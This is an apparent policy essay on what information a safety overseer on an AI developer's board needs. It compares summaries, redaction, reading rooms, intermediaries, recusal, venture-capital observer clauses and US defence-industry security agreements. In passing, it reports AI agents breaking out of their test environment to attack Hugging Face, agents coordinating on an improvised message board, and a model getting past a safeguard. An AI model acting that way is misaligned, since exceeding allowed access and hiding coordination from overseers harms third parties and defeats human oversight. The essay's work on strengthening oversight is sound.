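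The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each of them is true only some of the time.

Some evidence suggests that results are enough. METR read five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version of its sabotage report, and wrote that the redacted information did not greatly influence its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, similarly states that, except where noted, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. But METR could only say this because it had seen the redacted material. Its statements support giving the public a shorter version after an expert has read the full one, but they do not show that the expert never needed the full version.

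Details of the training process also changed METR's assessment. METR initially found a significant gap in the evidence on whether Anthropic's training environments rewarded the model for seeking power. It downgraded the gap to minor after Anthropic privately shared more results from its automated scan of those environments. METR also learned that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments, though staff had checked these by hand and found that they looked no worse than the rest.

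The Hugging Face attack is another example. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. A list of results would show that the agents broke out, but knowing how they were trained helps to explain why, and suggests that the next model might do the same if OpenAI trains it the same way. An overseer therefore needs the parts of the training recipe that shape a model's behaviour, though probably not the parts that only make training cheaper.

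Summarising results is difficult because someone must choose what to include before anyone knows what will matter. In May 2026 a team at OpenAI noticed that agents working on separate tasks were talking to each other on an improvised message board, but did not understand the significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a second warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity that staff traced to such a message board, and they decided that the evaluation could continue. An honest summary written for the company's directors that week might well have left the alert out.

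Paraphrasing can also lose evidence. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical commentary, complains that OpenAI's report on the attack, unlike METR's, contains essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models. What an agent wrote while planning an attack is evidence of what it was trying to do. A paraphrase saying that it "pursued its objective by unintended means" gives an overseer only the company's interpretation.

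Trusting a summary is risky even when its conclusion is correct. In its review of a different Anthropic report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research was very low, but thought the report did not give enough evidence to show this. A director who read only the conclusion would not have known how weak the evidence was.

The company may also decide what the summary covers. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The Next Web reports that an OpenAI team had already seen models reaching the open internet in late May. An accurate account of one week can still mislead readers about how long the company had been missing warning signs.

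Brundage and colleagues suggest several checks against selective disclosure. Auditors could sample logs at random, compare public documents with private ones, and draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. They also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers. A board overseer could likewise ask for ten randomly chosen incident reports each quarter, in full. This would make the summaries more trustworthy, but only because the overseer would also see some of the original records.

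### Commercial pressure as safety evidence

Even a perfect summary of results would leave out why the company accepted a risk, and the reason may be commercial. For instance, OpenAI's executives reportedly responded to a warning about weak monitoring by saying that testing had to keep pace with the release schedule. An overseer who doesn't know about the schedule can see that monitoring is weak, but would probably assume it was a mistake and ask for better software. One who knows about the schedule would expect the same problem to recur before the next launch.

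The objection to separating safety information from competitive information is that strategy is part of the safety evidence. In its account of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI says that keeping safeguards ahead of the risks must include "pacing capabilities when needed." How fast to build more capable models is also perhaps the most important strategic decision an AI developer makes. An overseer excluded from strategy discussions would therefore miss discussion of one of the company's own safety measures.

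OpenAI's legal commitments strengthen the objection further. Not For Private Gain explains that, under the agreements that allowed OpenAI's restructuring, directors of the for-profit company must consider only its mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. To check whether they followed that rule, an overseer has to know what was at stake financially and whether the directors discussed it, which test results alone can't show.

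A defender of separation could reply that competitive pressure shows up in ordinary safety records. If a rival's launch makes executives hurry, testing gets shorter, staff ask for exceptions and somebody overrules a warning. Without seeing a sales forecast, the overseer could receive the planned and actual length of every test, each change to a release date, and the name of whoever approved an exception.

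The reply works well for decisions the company has already made, but less well for pressure that has not yet had any visible effect. Suppose the board decides in January to beat a competitor to market by June. The safety team may not draw up a testing schedule until April, and by then the company may have promised the model to customers. An overseer who saw only safety records would find the problem three months late, when it would be much harder to fix.

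The objection shows that an overseer needs some information about strategy. It doesn't show that they need all of it, since most acquisitions, prices and marketing plans have little bearing on risk. A developer could give the overseer a list of the promises that a safety delay would break, such as a launch date given to investors or a delivery date in a contract. The list could leave out prices and, in most cases, names. It would still reveal some plans, so a developer would have more reason to withhold it from an overseer with ties to a competitor.

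### Making information less sensitive

A company can sometimes make information less sensitive and keep most of its value for safety. Each method for doing this loses something.

Delay works because rivals learn little from old plans. The European Union suggests that information may count as historical once it is several times older than the industry's usual pricing cycle or contract length. A new AI model can be out of date within months, so information in this industry may lose its sensitivity fairly quickly. But an overseer who learns about a release afterwards can't influence it. Delay is also a problem for other companies that might have the same weakness. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes executives pressing for details of the Hugging Face attack while OpenAI said it would publish a technical report once its review was complete. OpenAI disclosed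 its models' role on 21 July, and the report appeared on 26 August. Delay is therefore better suited to the background of a closed incident than to anything the overseer still has to decide or argue about.

Competition authorities once treated aggregated data, which combines many figures into one, as fairly safe, but the OECD now warns against assuming so. It cites an economic model in which total sales figures are enough to sustain near-perfect collusion, because firms can work out from them what their rivals did. This is easiest when there are few firms. If two developers publish their combined computing power, each can subtract its own figure to learn the other's. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so industry totals may protect them less than they expect.

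Within a single company, aggregation is more likely to cause problems for the overseer. If a company reports only that it had 14 incidents this quarter, down from 20, the overseer can't tell whether one of the 14 was an agent breaking into another company. Safety often depends on the single worst event, which a total hides. A company could give totals for minor incidents and describe each serious one separately, but somebody would still have to judge which were serious.

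Reporting a range hides the exact figure but shows its rough size. The European Union recommends this to companies that must share information under a regulation, where a range is enough to comply. Whether ranges help an overseer depends on where the boundaries fall. Suppose a company's rules require extra safeguards when a model scores 50 or more on a test of hacking ability. A range of 40 to 60 doesn't show whether the rule applies. Ranges of 0 to 49 and 50 to 100 do, but they would hide a model's rise from 20 last year to 49 this year. Narrower ranges just below 50 would give the overseer some warning.

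Reading rooms let an overseer see complete documents without taking copies away. Brundage and colleagues describe similar arrangements in company takeovers, where outsiders study confidential files in a "clean room", a physical or digital space cut off from other systems. Reading rooms greatly reduce the risk of a leak, but the overseer loses time and the chance to consult colleagues, and may have to rely on memory when writing up a concern. The company might also record which documents the overseer opens and so learn what worries them.

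A reading room does not stop plans from reaching a rival, because the reader remembers them. To prevent this, companies use "clean teams", people who see the confidential information but stay out of decisions where it could create a conflict. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new Horizontal Guidelines* explains that European guidance proposes clean teams or trustees when competitors need to exchange sensitive information. An overseer who advises several developers would find it hard to join a clean team, since they might have to give up the rest of their work.

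A trusted intermediary reads the original and tells the overseer whether the summary is fair. METR has done something close to this for the public. It compared the redacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report with the full text and asked:

- what kind of material Anthropic had removed, and how much
- whether the stated reasons for removing it were sound
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's
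- whether anything removed mattered to METR's own disagreements with the report

METR mostly approved of the redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of the five as protecting intellectual property, but METR noted that one of those four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. METR also thought that Anthropic could publish part of one redacted passage with little downside.

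An intermediary can also miss things, as METR's review shows. Anthropic had shared other information in private correspondence, and METR did not assess whether it was appropriate to leave each piece of it out of the report. METR's review also came after the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident, and METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion without that track record. A board overseer deciding whether to oppose a release would not have that evidence.

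An intermediary may also need to apply a higher standard to a board paper than to a public report. Sato, who works at METR, listed what METR had removed from a public report on an OpenAI model, including longer extracts of the model's reasoning and details of an "assurance checklist". He said that the redactions changed none of the conclusions, and that such a review was reasonable for a document not meant as robust formal oversight. A paper for a safety overseer does have that purpose, so the intermediary should be stricter about what the company leaves out.

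An AI system could act as the intermediary, and Brundage and colleagues propose AI-written summaries of material too sensitive to share directly. Anthropic has tried something related by having a Claude model review its risk assessment. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude took 24 minutes and judged one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Claude also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the incidents most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published a more abstract version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. That speed would help before a release, but as Claude pointed out, a developer's own model is not independent of the developer. An overseer would have more reason to trust a system that the developer had not built, with a person checking a sample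 of its work against the originals.

A reading room is usually the best of these methods for an overseer with no ties to rivals, because the overseer sees everything and the company keeps the documents. An overseer who also advises a competitor will more often need an intermediary, and should have the right to choose the intermediary and send them back with further questions.

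## Recusal, closed committees and exclusion from strategy

A developer can keep an overseer away from board business in four main ways. In a recusal, the overseer steps out of one discussion or decision because of a conflict of interest. A closed committee handles a matter without the overseer, who isn't a member. Exclusion by subject keeps the overseer out of every discussion of a topic, such as strategy. The developer can also withhold or redact papers, even if the overseer attends the discussion.

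The table shows how these restrictions typically work, though a company and an overseer can agree on other terms.

| | What triggers it | Who usually decides | Whether the overseer finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recusal from an item | A conflict of interest on that item | The overseer, or the board if they disagree | Yes |
| Exclusion from a committee | Not being a member | The board, when it sets up the committee | Usually knows that the committee exists, but not what it discussed |
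| Exclusion from a subject | The label on the item | Whoever writes the agenda, often the chair and management | Only if the agenda lists the item |
| Withheld or redacted papers | The contents of the paper | Whoever prepares the board papers, often with lawyers | Yes for a blacked-out passage, often no for a missing paper |

An overseer can argue against a recusal because both sides know about it. A missing paper is much harder to challenge.

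Excluding overseers from strategy discussions is also a problem because the company alone decides what "strategy" covers. The boards of some foreign-owned defence contractors also exclude members by subject, but there a government decides what is classified. At an AI developer, the chair could list a training run under "strategy" one quarter and "research update" the next. OpenAI's published terms avoid this problem by letting the SSC's chair attend all of the PBC board's meetings.

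If the overseer is a director, Delaware law discourages secret exclusions. McLaughlin and McGovern (2019), in *Corporate Litigation*, describe transparency as the hallmark of lawful screening. In a dispute at the office-rental company WeWork, the judge, Bouchard, ruled that managers had no authority to withhold the company's privileged information from a director on their own initiative. In the Kalisman case, another judge, Laster, noted that courts had not fully settled how much a closed committee must tell the rest of the board. Overseers who are only observers have to rely on their contracts for any rights to information or notice of exclusion.

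### The model exclusion clause

The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), which represents American investors in start-ups, publishes model contracts that many companies use as a starting point. According to an MIT guide for founders, an investor's proposed terms will probably include nearly all the concepts in the NVCA's version.

Under NVCA's *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2025), an investor with enough shares can send an observer to all board meetings. The observer receives the notices, minutes, written consents and other materials the company gives its directors. The written consents are useful because they show decisions the board made without meeting. The observer agrees to keep everything confidential, but the company can still, on several grounds, withhold information or exclude the observer from all or part of a meeting.

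One ground for excluding an observer is legal privilege, which an outsider's presence can destroy. *Board Observers*, a guide by the law firm Stradley Ronon, therefore recommends an express right to exclude observers from discussions with lawyers. Protecting privilege is reasonable, but lawyers will probably attend any board discussion of a serious AI incident. If they stay for the whole discussion, the company may ask the observer to leave for all of it, including the parts that contain no legal advice.

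The company can also exclude the observer to prevent disclosure of "trade secrets or highly confidential information". The agreement does not define "highly confidential information", so the company has a lot of room to interpret the phrase.

Another ground covers anything reasonably likely to create "a competitive harm or competitive disadvantage". This could include a failed safety test, since customers might move to a rival if they heard about it.

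Conflicts of interest are a narrower ground for exclusion in one respect, because the observer can be excluded only from parts of the meeting that relate "solely" to the conflict. An observer could therefore argue for staying if the board discussed a takeover together with its effects on the safety team. But a possible conflict is enough for exclusion, so a developer might claim that an organisation that campaigns for slower releases has a conflict whenever the board discusses a release.

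The last ground, which is optional, applies if the investor or observer is a competitor. It could end the observer's access altogether, because it isn't tied to any particular item. A competitor is anyone engaged "directly or indirectly" in the company's line of business, except financial investors that own less than 20% of a rival and cannot choose any of its directors. A fund with 19% of a rival AI developer could therefore be exempt, while a nonprofit that trains its own models for safety research might count as a competitor.

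NVCA's clause lets "the Company" exclude an observer without announcing the exclusion, giving reasons or allowing a review. It doesn't name a decision-maker, so a manager might make the decision. The observer's right to attend covers board meetings but not committee meetings. That right ends just before the company first sells shares to the public, because a listed company has to limit what it tells investors to what it has filed with the regulator. This reason applies more to an investor who might trade on the information than to an overseer who owns no shares.

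Some companies have agreed to different terms. Law Insider's *Common use of Observer Rights Clause in Contracts* collects clauses from real agreements. One admits observers to committees and entitles them to papers at the same time as directors. Another, from the biotech company Gossamer Bio, does not let the company exclude observers to protect "highly confidential information" or avoid competitive harm. But it allows exclusion if access "could" endanger privilege, an easier test to meet than NVCA's "reasonably likely". Radius Health, a drug company, let the charity Wellcome appoint an observer but made its own board's decisions about what was privileged or confidential "final and binding", according to Law Insider.

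Companies insist on such broad rights because, as Morrison Foerster's *Common Provisions in Venture Capital Term Sheets* explains, observers owe the company no fiduciary duties and the company protects itself by contract instead.

### How a trade secrets ground could empty the seat

If a safety overseer accepted NVCA's clause unchanged, the company could plausibly withhold its training plans, evaluation results, incident reports and release dates, and share only routine business such as the accounts and the office lease. A training plan might describe a new method, which is a trade secret. Evaluation results might show what an unreleased model can do, which is highly confidential, and an incident report might explain how that model got past a safeguard. Knowing the release date would help a rival.

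The clause protects secrets that the observer has already promised to keep confidential. A developer could reply that the promise only lets it sue after a leak, and that suing can't make a leaked training method secret again. This is a good reason to withhold the full details of the method, but a much weaker reason to withhold a test score or the fact that a safeguard failed.

Investors can accept the clause because they have other ways to put pressure on the company. A start-up that shut out an investor's observer without good reason would probably struggle to raise money from that investor again, whereas a safety organisation rarely has any money to withhold.

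Companies apply confidentiality labels very broadly. For *Careless whispers*, Franca and Doherty interviewed three people at each of 12 public limited companies in Slovenia in late 2017: the chief executive or a board member, a workers' representative on the board, and a member of the works council, a separate body that represents employees. In most of the companies, the board treated nearly everything it discussed as confidential. The study is small and concerns a country where trust between managers and workers is low, so the pattern may be weaker elsewhere.

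The Slovenian representatives could at least read the papers, because the law gives them the same information as other members of the supervisory board. The confidentiality label only made it difficult or impossible for them to discuss the papers with the works council. Under NVCA's clause, a company could prevent an observer from seeing its papers at all by labelling them "highly confidential".

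### One agenda under three rules

An invented example shows how much the choice of restriction can matter. An AI developer's board has twelve items of business this quarter. Its safety observer is a professor with no ties to rival developers, but the professor's university buys the company's models and owns shares in a start-up that the company wants to acquire. The professor could attend under one of three rules:

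- Exclusion by subject: the professor leaves for anything the company classes as strategy.
- Exclusion by committee: the professor attends the full board but no committees. One committee handles accounts and incidents, another handles pay, and a third handles fundraising and acquisitions. The full board hears only that each committee has done its work.
- Item-by-item recusal: the professor leaves only for a conflict of interest, and the company must give its reasons in writing.

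Under all three rules, the professor also leaves when lawyers advise the board.

| Item | Relevant to safety? | By subject | By committee | Item by item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Quarterly accounts | No | Hears | Misses | Hears |
| 2. Training plan for the next model | Yes | Misses | Hears | Hears |
| 3. Evaluation results for a finished model | Yes | Hears | Hears | Hears |
| 4. Report on an agent that left its test environment | Yes | Hears | Misses | Hears |
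| 5. Release date of the finished model | Yes | Misses | Hears | Hears |
| 6. Pricing | No | Misses | Hears | Misses |
| 7. Fundraising, including a launch date promised to investors | Yes | Misses | Misses | Hears |
| 8. Executive bonuses tied to launches | Yes | Hears | Misses | Hears |
| 9. Acquisition of the start-up | No | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| 10. Computing power for products and for safety | Yes | Misses | Hears | Hears |
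| 11. Legal advice on the incident | Yes | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| 12. Office lease | No | Hears | Hears | Hears |
| Items missed | | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Safety items missed, out of 8 | | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Excluding the professor by subject does the most damage here. The professor could hear that the finished model had done badly in evaluations, then have to leave while the board set the release date. They would also learn that executives earn bonuses for launches, but not what launch date the company had promised investors.

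The professor misses nearly as much when excluded from committees, and the amount missed could change each quarter even if the rule did not. If the board sent the training plan and the release date to a closed committee, the professor would miss eight items, six of them relevant to safety.

Item-by-item recusal does best, but only if the overseer has few conflicts. If the professor also advised a rival developer, they would probably have to leave during discussion of the training plan, the release date and the division of computing power. They would then miss six items, four of them relevant to safety, which is no better than exclusion by committee. A company acting in bad faith could also invent a conflict for every item, though it would have to justify each one in writing.

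### When decisions move elsewhere

All of this assumes that the board makes its decisions in its listed meetings. Displacement means moving a decision to where an unwelcome person can't hear or influence it. For example, the chief executive might phone a few directors before a meeting and settle a release date with them. The full board would then approve the date in two minutes, with the overseer present. This would break no attendance rule, but the overseer would have missed the real discussion.

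The Morgans Hotel directors planned a hotel deal without the knowledge of Kalisman, a fellow director, then used a meeting of their special committee to move their discussions to a subcommittee of everyone except him. A court later blocked the deal and stopped the company from delaying its annual stockholder vote past mid-June, as Wachtell Lipton (2013) recounts. Stockholders then elected every candidate on the slate opposing the board. Kalisman's side could win because it had a large shareholding and could vote it in an election, which a safety overseer probably couldn't do.

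Evidence from a wider range of companies comes from Europe, where many countries give employees seats on boards. In Germany, employees' representatives hold a third of the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with 500 to 2,000 employees, and half in most larger ones (Fulton, 2020, *Codetermination in Germany*). The supervisory board appoints and monitors the managers who run the company. Employee representatives have the same rights and duties as the shareholders' representatives, although in most of the larger companies the chair can break a tie for the shareholders. The two groups often meet separately before the full board does. This can help employees too, since they use these meetings to agree on an approach and on what to ask managers.

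The main study of where boards make their decisions is a survey the European Trade Union Institute ran between 2009 and 2012. Conchon and Waddington (2015), in *Praxis der Mitbestimmung in Europa*, analysed 4,155 replies from employee representatives in sixteen countries and in companies registered under European Union law. About a quarter of recipients returned the questionnaire, according to the University of Manchester's *The UK policy challenges implicit in board-level employee representation* (2014).

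Only 40% of respondents said their board really made its most important decisions in formal board meetings. Another 30% chose preparatory meetings without employee representatives, and 4% chose subcommittees. In Germany and Austria, 32% chose board meetings, 23% chose preparatory meetings without employee representatives, and 28% chose preparatory meetings with shareholders' representatives. It is unclear whether any employee representatives attended that last group of meetings.

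The survey also asked representatives how they saw their own role. Overall, 45% said that the board merely informed or consulted them, compared with 67% of those who thought decisions happened in meetings without them. The 45% includes this group, so the gap between the group and the other representatives is more than 22 percentage points. If the group makes up 30% of respondents, the figure for everyone else is about 36%.

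This is decent evidence that displacement is common, but weaker evidence that it causes a loss of influence. The answers are opinions, and representatives can't directly observe meetings they don't attend. Representatives who feel powerless may be more likely to suspect that others are deciding in private. The institute is linked to trade unions, and representatives with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. Even so, these problems seem unlikely to explain the whole result.

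Respondents outside the French-speaking countries were generally satisfied with the quality and timing of the information they received, so Conchon and Waddington concluded that poor information did not explain the respondents' lack of power. Displacement may therefore do less harm to an overseer who mainly wants facts than to one who wants to change decisions. But a safety overseer also needs to know why the board accepted a risk, and directors are likely to discuss that in the private meeting.

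The German results also suggest that one overseer would have little influence. Where employees held a third of the seats, 54% of representatives said the board only informed or consulted them, compared with 34% in the large companies where employees held half. A single safety observer has no vote and a much smaller share of the board than either group.

A stricter right to attend could push more discussions outside board meetings. If the overseer can never be asked to leave, directors who want to discuss a delicate acquisition have more reason to do so by phone. Letting the board openly exclude the overseer from that item may keep other discussions in the meeting. This supports allowing a few narrow exclusions, but not a general exclusion from strategy.

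### Preventing abuse

A developer and an overseer could agree that, by default, the overseer would attend every board and committee meeting and receive every paper unless the company showed that a listed ground for exclusion applied. The company would also have to use the narrowest exclusion that would work, such as closing ten minutes of a meeting or blacking out one paragraph. A lending agreement quoted by Law Insider provides a precedent for this limit, committing a company to use its "best efforts" to withhold no more than necessary.

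The company should keep a log of exclusions and send it to the overseer after each meeting. Each entry could give the item, the reason for the exclusion, who made the decision, the length of the discussion or document, and whether the matter affected safety. "Commercial reasons" would not be an acceptable entry, but "price negotiations with a supplier, 15 minutes, no effect on testing or release" would. Over a year, the log would show whether exclusions were rare or routine. It would mostly help against careless or excessive exclusions, because it would not record private phone calls and a dishonest manager could leave things out.

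The log also protects the overseer's reputation. The University of Manchester briefing warns that employee representatives may take the blame for decisions they had no power to affect. A developer could similarly point to the safety expert on its board when people criticise a release. If the minutes record that the expert was out of the room, the developer can't honestly claim that the expert approved the release.

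Someone other than the full board needs to review disputed exclusions. An independent director is a practical choice because directors can already read the company's papers, so the review doesn't expose secrets to another outsider. The director could have 48 hours to read the withheld material and decide whether the overseer should see it. The board would have to postpone any related release or training run until the director decides. But an independent director may know little about AI and may be reluctant to overrule the chief executive. The overseer should therefore have a say in choosing the director, and the director should be able to consult a technical expert under a confidentiality agreement. A term like the one at Radius Health, which makes the board's own view final, would make this review pointless.

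The most valuable protection would be a rule that the company cannot withhold safety items from the overseer. The contract would list these items, such as evaluation results, serious incidents, training plans, release dates, and any promise or bonus that a safety delay would affect. The company could remove a price or the technical details of a method, but it could not cite trade secrets or competitive harm to withhold the rest. If the overseer had a genuine conflict of interest, a substitute agreed in advance would attend.

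The company could keep its lawyers' advice private but would have to tell the overseer the facts of any incident, including what the system did, which safeguard failed and what has changed since. The lawyers could advise the board in a part of the meeting that the overseer does not attend.

In the hypothetical example, this rule would undo most of the harm caused by exclusion by subject. The professor would regain access to the training plan, the release date, the promise to investors and the division of computing power. They would still miss the pricing, the acquisition and the legal advice, as they would under item-by-item recusal.

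None of these measures stops directors from settling a matter before the meeting. A contract could discourage this by barring the company from carrying out a listed decision until the overseer has had the papers for, say, five working days and has discussed them with the board. The same condition would apply to written consents and committee decisions. Directors could still decide beforehand, but they would have to explain their reasons to the overseer before the company could act.

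## Boards that already restrict what some members see

Some American defence companies have foreign investors or owners but work on classified contracts, so certain directors on their boards may not see certain information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, a company is under foreign influence if a foreign interest has the power to direct its affairs in a way that could expose classified information or disrupt a classified contract. Such a company can't access classified information until it adopts protective measures that satisfy the government.

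Many of these measures change who sits on the board. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, approves and supervises most of them. The law firm Holland & Knight (2022) reported that more than 600 facilities were operating under such measures.

### Three kinds of agreement

The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the detailed rules. If a foreign shareholder has too few votes to put anyone on the board, a board resolution may be enough. Otherwise, the main options are a security control agreement, a special security agreement and a proxy agreement.

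A security control agreement suits a company whose foreign investor has a right to a board seat but does not control the company. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* gives the example of a Danish corporation with 25% of the votes. A company under such an agreement must have at least one outside director, who must be a US citizen with a security clearance.

A special security agreement applies when a foreign owner controls the company. The owner keeps a direct voice in the business, but the owner's representatives cannot be a majority of the board. The company may also need a government ruling that access is in the national interest before it can handle the most sensitive material, such as top secret information.

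Under a proxy agreement, the owner has no seat on the board. Three US citizens approved by the government become directors and cast the owner's votes. They need the owner's consent only to sell the company's assets, pledge its shares, merge it, dissolve it or file for bankruptcy. A voting trust is nearly identical, except that the owner also transfers legal title to the shares.

| | Security control agreement | Special security agreement | Proxy agreement |
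|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign investor's position | Has a right to a board seat, but no control | Controls the company | Controls the company |
| Investor's own representatives on the board | Yes | Yes, but never a majority | No |
| Government-approved outsiders | At least one outside director | Three outside directors | Three proxy holders |
| Investor's say in the business | Direct | Direct | Only on a few major decisions |
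| Company's access to classified information | No special limit | May need a special ruling for the most sensitive kinds | No special limit |

### Inside directors, outside directors and the security committee

Under a special security agreement, as DCSA outlines it, three outside directors sit with one or two company officers who have clearances and one or two inside directors, who represent the owner and have no clearance. The inside directors can argue and vote on business, but they may not see classified or export-controlled information, meaning technology that US law restricts from going abroad.

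The outside directors can still lose a vote. On the largest board of this kind, the two officers and two inside directors could outvote them four to three. GAO's *Defense Industrial Security* (1996), a review by Congress's audit agency, warned that such an alliance was possible.

The owner selects the outside directors, but the government must approve them. They must live in the United States, hold a clearance and have no earlier involvement with the company, its affiliates or the owner. Their duties, according to DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities*, include enforcing the agreement and acting in the company's best interests in a way consistent with national security.

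The outside directors and the cleared officers, but not the inside directors, form a permanent board committee called the government security committee. The committee makes sure the company has rules for protecting classified information and follows them, and that it promptly investigates and reports violations. Its main adviser is the facility security officer, an employee who runs day-to-day security. Management picks this officer, but the committee's chair must agree to the appointment and any replacement.

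The restrictions also apply outside the boardroom, because an inside director excluded from a classified briefing could otherwise learn its contents from an engineer. The company therefore writes access plans for the government to approve. A technology control plan covers measures such as badges, escorts and separate work areas. An electronic communications plan shows which computer networks the company shares with its owner and which ones the owner cannot reach. The company and its owner also generally can't share an address.

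Every year the committee's chair sends the government a compliance report. It must describe any accidental or deliberate breach and what the company did about it, as well as any changes to the board or ownership. Officials also meet the committee at least once a year. Special security and proxy agreements expire after five years.

### How a safety overseer's position differs

The defence agreements let the owner's representative join business discussions but keep them out of security matters. A limited seat would roughly reverse this for a safety overseer, who would see safety matters but not the business. The overseer would do a job like an outside director's, though the restrictions would be more like those on an inside director.

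Under the standard defence agreements, outside directors are full members of the board, and the government wants them to understand the business. The Defense Security Service's *Partnering With Outside Directors & Proxy Holders To Strengthen FOCI Boards* (2018) says they should discuss strategy and finance with management between meetings. It warns that a board made up only of security experts might enforce the agreement to the letter while the business failed. This is some evidence against excluding a safety overseer from strategy, but it isn't decisive, because the government wants outside directors partly to keep a useful supplier solvent.

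One contractor that GAO reviewed had an arrangement closer to a limited seat. Foreign investors owned 49% of this aerospace company and chose four of its ten directors. Any one of the four could block 16 kinds of decision, including the annual budget, and any two could block another 11. The company had a security committee of three approved outsiders and four company officials, but no outside directors. At first the outsiders had no right to attend board meetings. A 1992 revision still gave them no general right to attend, but it let the foreign directors use their vetoes only if the outsiders were present.

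The outsiders seem to have learned little. They came to the company only for quarterly committee meetings. The company's president chaired those meetings, set the agenda and mostly talked about current and future business rather than security. An AI developer could make a safety overseer ineffective in the same way, without withholding any documents.

Several parts of the defence system would carry over to AI developers fairly easily. A government body could vet the overseer, and the company would need its consent to remove them. The older special security agreements were weak on this point because they let the owner replace any director for any reason. A written access plan could list the systems, papers and staff open to the overseer, and an annual report could record every time the company departed from it. The overseer could also have a say in hiring and replacing the developer's head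 of safety, as the committee's chair does with the security officer.

Other parts of the defence model would not carry over to AI developers. The developer, rather than a government, would decide what to classify. Defence inspectors mainly look for leaks, while a safety overseer's main problem would be information the company wrongly withheld.

### How well the agreements work

There is better public evidence on how diligently people have run these agreements than on whether they prevent leaks. GAO's *Defense Industrial Security* (1990) reports that defence officials knew of no leak connected with special security agreements, but that most of the current and former officials GAO asked thought the policy inadequate. The lack of known leaks is only mildly reassuring, since a company may never discover that somebody has spied on it.

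The most detailed study is still GAO's 1996 review, which examined 14 companies between 1992 and 1995. Its staff read board minutes, visitor logs and telephone bills, and interviewed the government-approved outsiders. They did not choose the companies at random, so the results may not represent all 54 firms then under these agreements. They also did not investigate whether classified information had leaked.

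The outsiders appeared actively involved in overseeing both management and security at only two of the 14 companies. At six, their monitoring ranged from limited to almost nonexistent. They received between $1,500 and $75,000 a year, usually for attending four meetings. When officials suggested closer monitoring at two companies, some outsiders flatly refused, saying they had held important positions and such detailed work was not their role. The Defense Department disputed GAO's view that most of them did little, but accepted that some needed to be more active.

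Meanwhile, the owners' staff visited the companies often. One company under a special security agreement had 236 visits in a year, averaging about a week each, so four or five were probably under way on a typical day. Many visits were for legitimate joint work, but the reports staff filed afterwards usually named only the people and the programme, so it was impossible to tell what they had discussed. GAO was particularly concerned about contact between engineers, because most of a contractor's technology was with them rather than with the board.

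Some of the outsiders also had conflicts of interest. At one company, a proxy holder was also the part-time chief executive. The two roles together took around eight days a month and paid about $272,000 a year, including $50,000 for serving as proxy holder. When government investigators looked into possible violations there, the proxy holders cited their fiduciary duty and refused to let the investigators interview employees without company supervision. A safety overseer with a director's duties could have the same conflict.

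The review also describes a case in which outside directors helped a security officer. The officer wanted a new safeguard, but the company's president overruled the request. The officer then went to the outside directors, who agreed that the company needed the safeguard and required the president to adopt it. The directors let the company's executives believe that the idea had come from the board's outside members, which protected the officer. GAO noted that a less confident officer might never have approached the directors. Safety staff at an AI developer would likewise need to know and trust the overseer before a dispute arose.

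Independence from management seems to make the biggest difference. GAO describes a 1993 government survey of foreign-owned contractors, which concluded that outsiders were most successful when they had their own procedures for checking how the company carried out the agreement, and less successful when they relied mainly on management. The survey reflects officials' judgement rather than a measured outcome, but it fits what GAO saw at the 14 companies.

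Later reviews found weaknesses in the government's supervision. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2005) examined 27 case files and found that the government depended on contractors to report their own foreign dealings, which some did months late. One foreign-owned company appeared to have had access to classified information for at least six months before any protective measure was in place. Officials didn't know how many companies were under protective measures or how well they were complying. The Defense Department rejected GAO's recommendations and said its process was adequate, but GAO replied that the department had offered no evidence for this.

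By the time of GAO's *Protecting Classified Information* (2018), the department had carried out 13 of 16 earlier recommendations and had become better at identifying foreign influence. But it could not review security at about 60% of all cleared facilities in fiscal 2016. Facilities with foreign-influence agreements were among the top priorities for review, so a larger share of them was probably reviewed.

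Resources still look thin. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) counted just over 4,600 reviews in fiscal 2025, in a programme with more than 12,500 facilities. Official guidance generally calls for a review every 12 or 18 months, which would require more than 8,000 a year. The reviews and other reporting found 815 violations, but that total includes American-owned contractors, so it does not show how restricted boards in particular perform. The Pentagon's inspector general has separately found that policies on national interest rulings do not clearly assign responsibilities, according to Inside Defense.

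The government has tried to make outside directors more active. In 2018 the Defense Security Service planned to reject most nominees who already served on more than three other boards, require training within 45 days of approval, and have boards evaluate their outside directors regularly. It also said it would withdraw approval from directors who could no longer do the job effectively, after giving them notice and a chance to respond. An AI regulator could adopt these rules with very few changes.

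### TikTok and ICANN

TikTok's American business also has a foreign investor's representative on its board. In September 2025, White House officials said that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, would choose one of the planned joint venture's seven directors, and that this director would be excluded from the security committee. As in the defence agreements, the investor would have a say in the business but not in the board's security work. Excluding a director from a committee does not by itself stop them from reading its papers or hearing its report to the full board, so the venture's own agreement would have to settle whether this director could do either.

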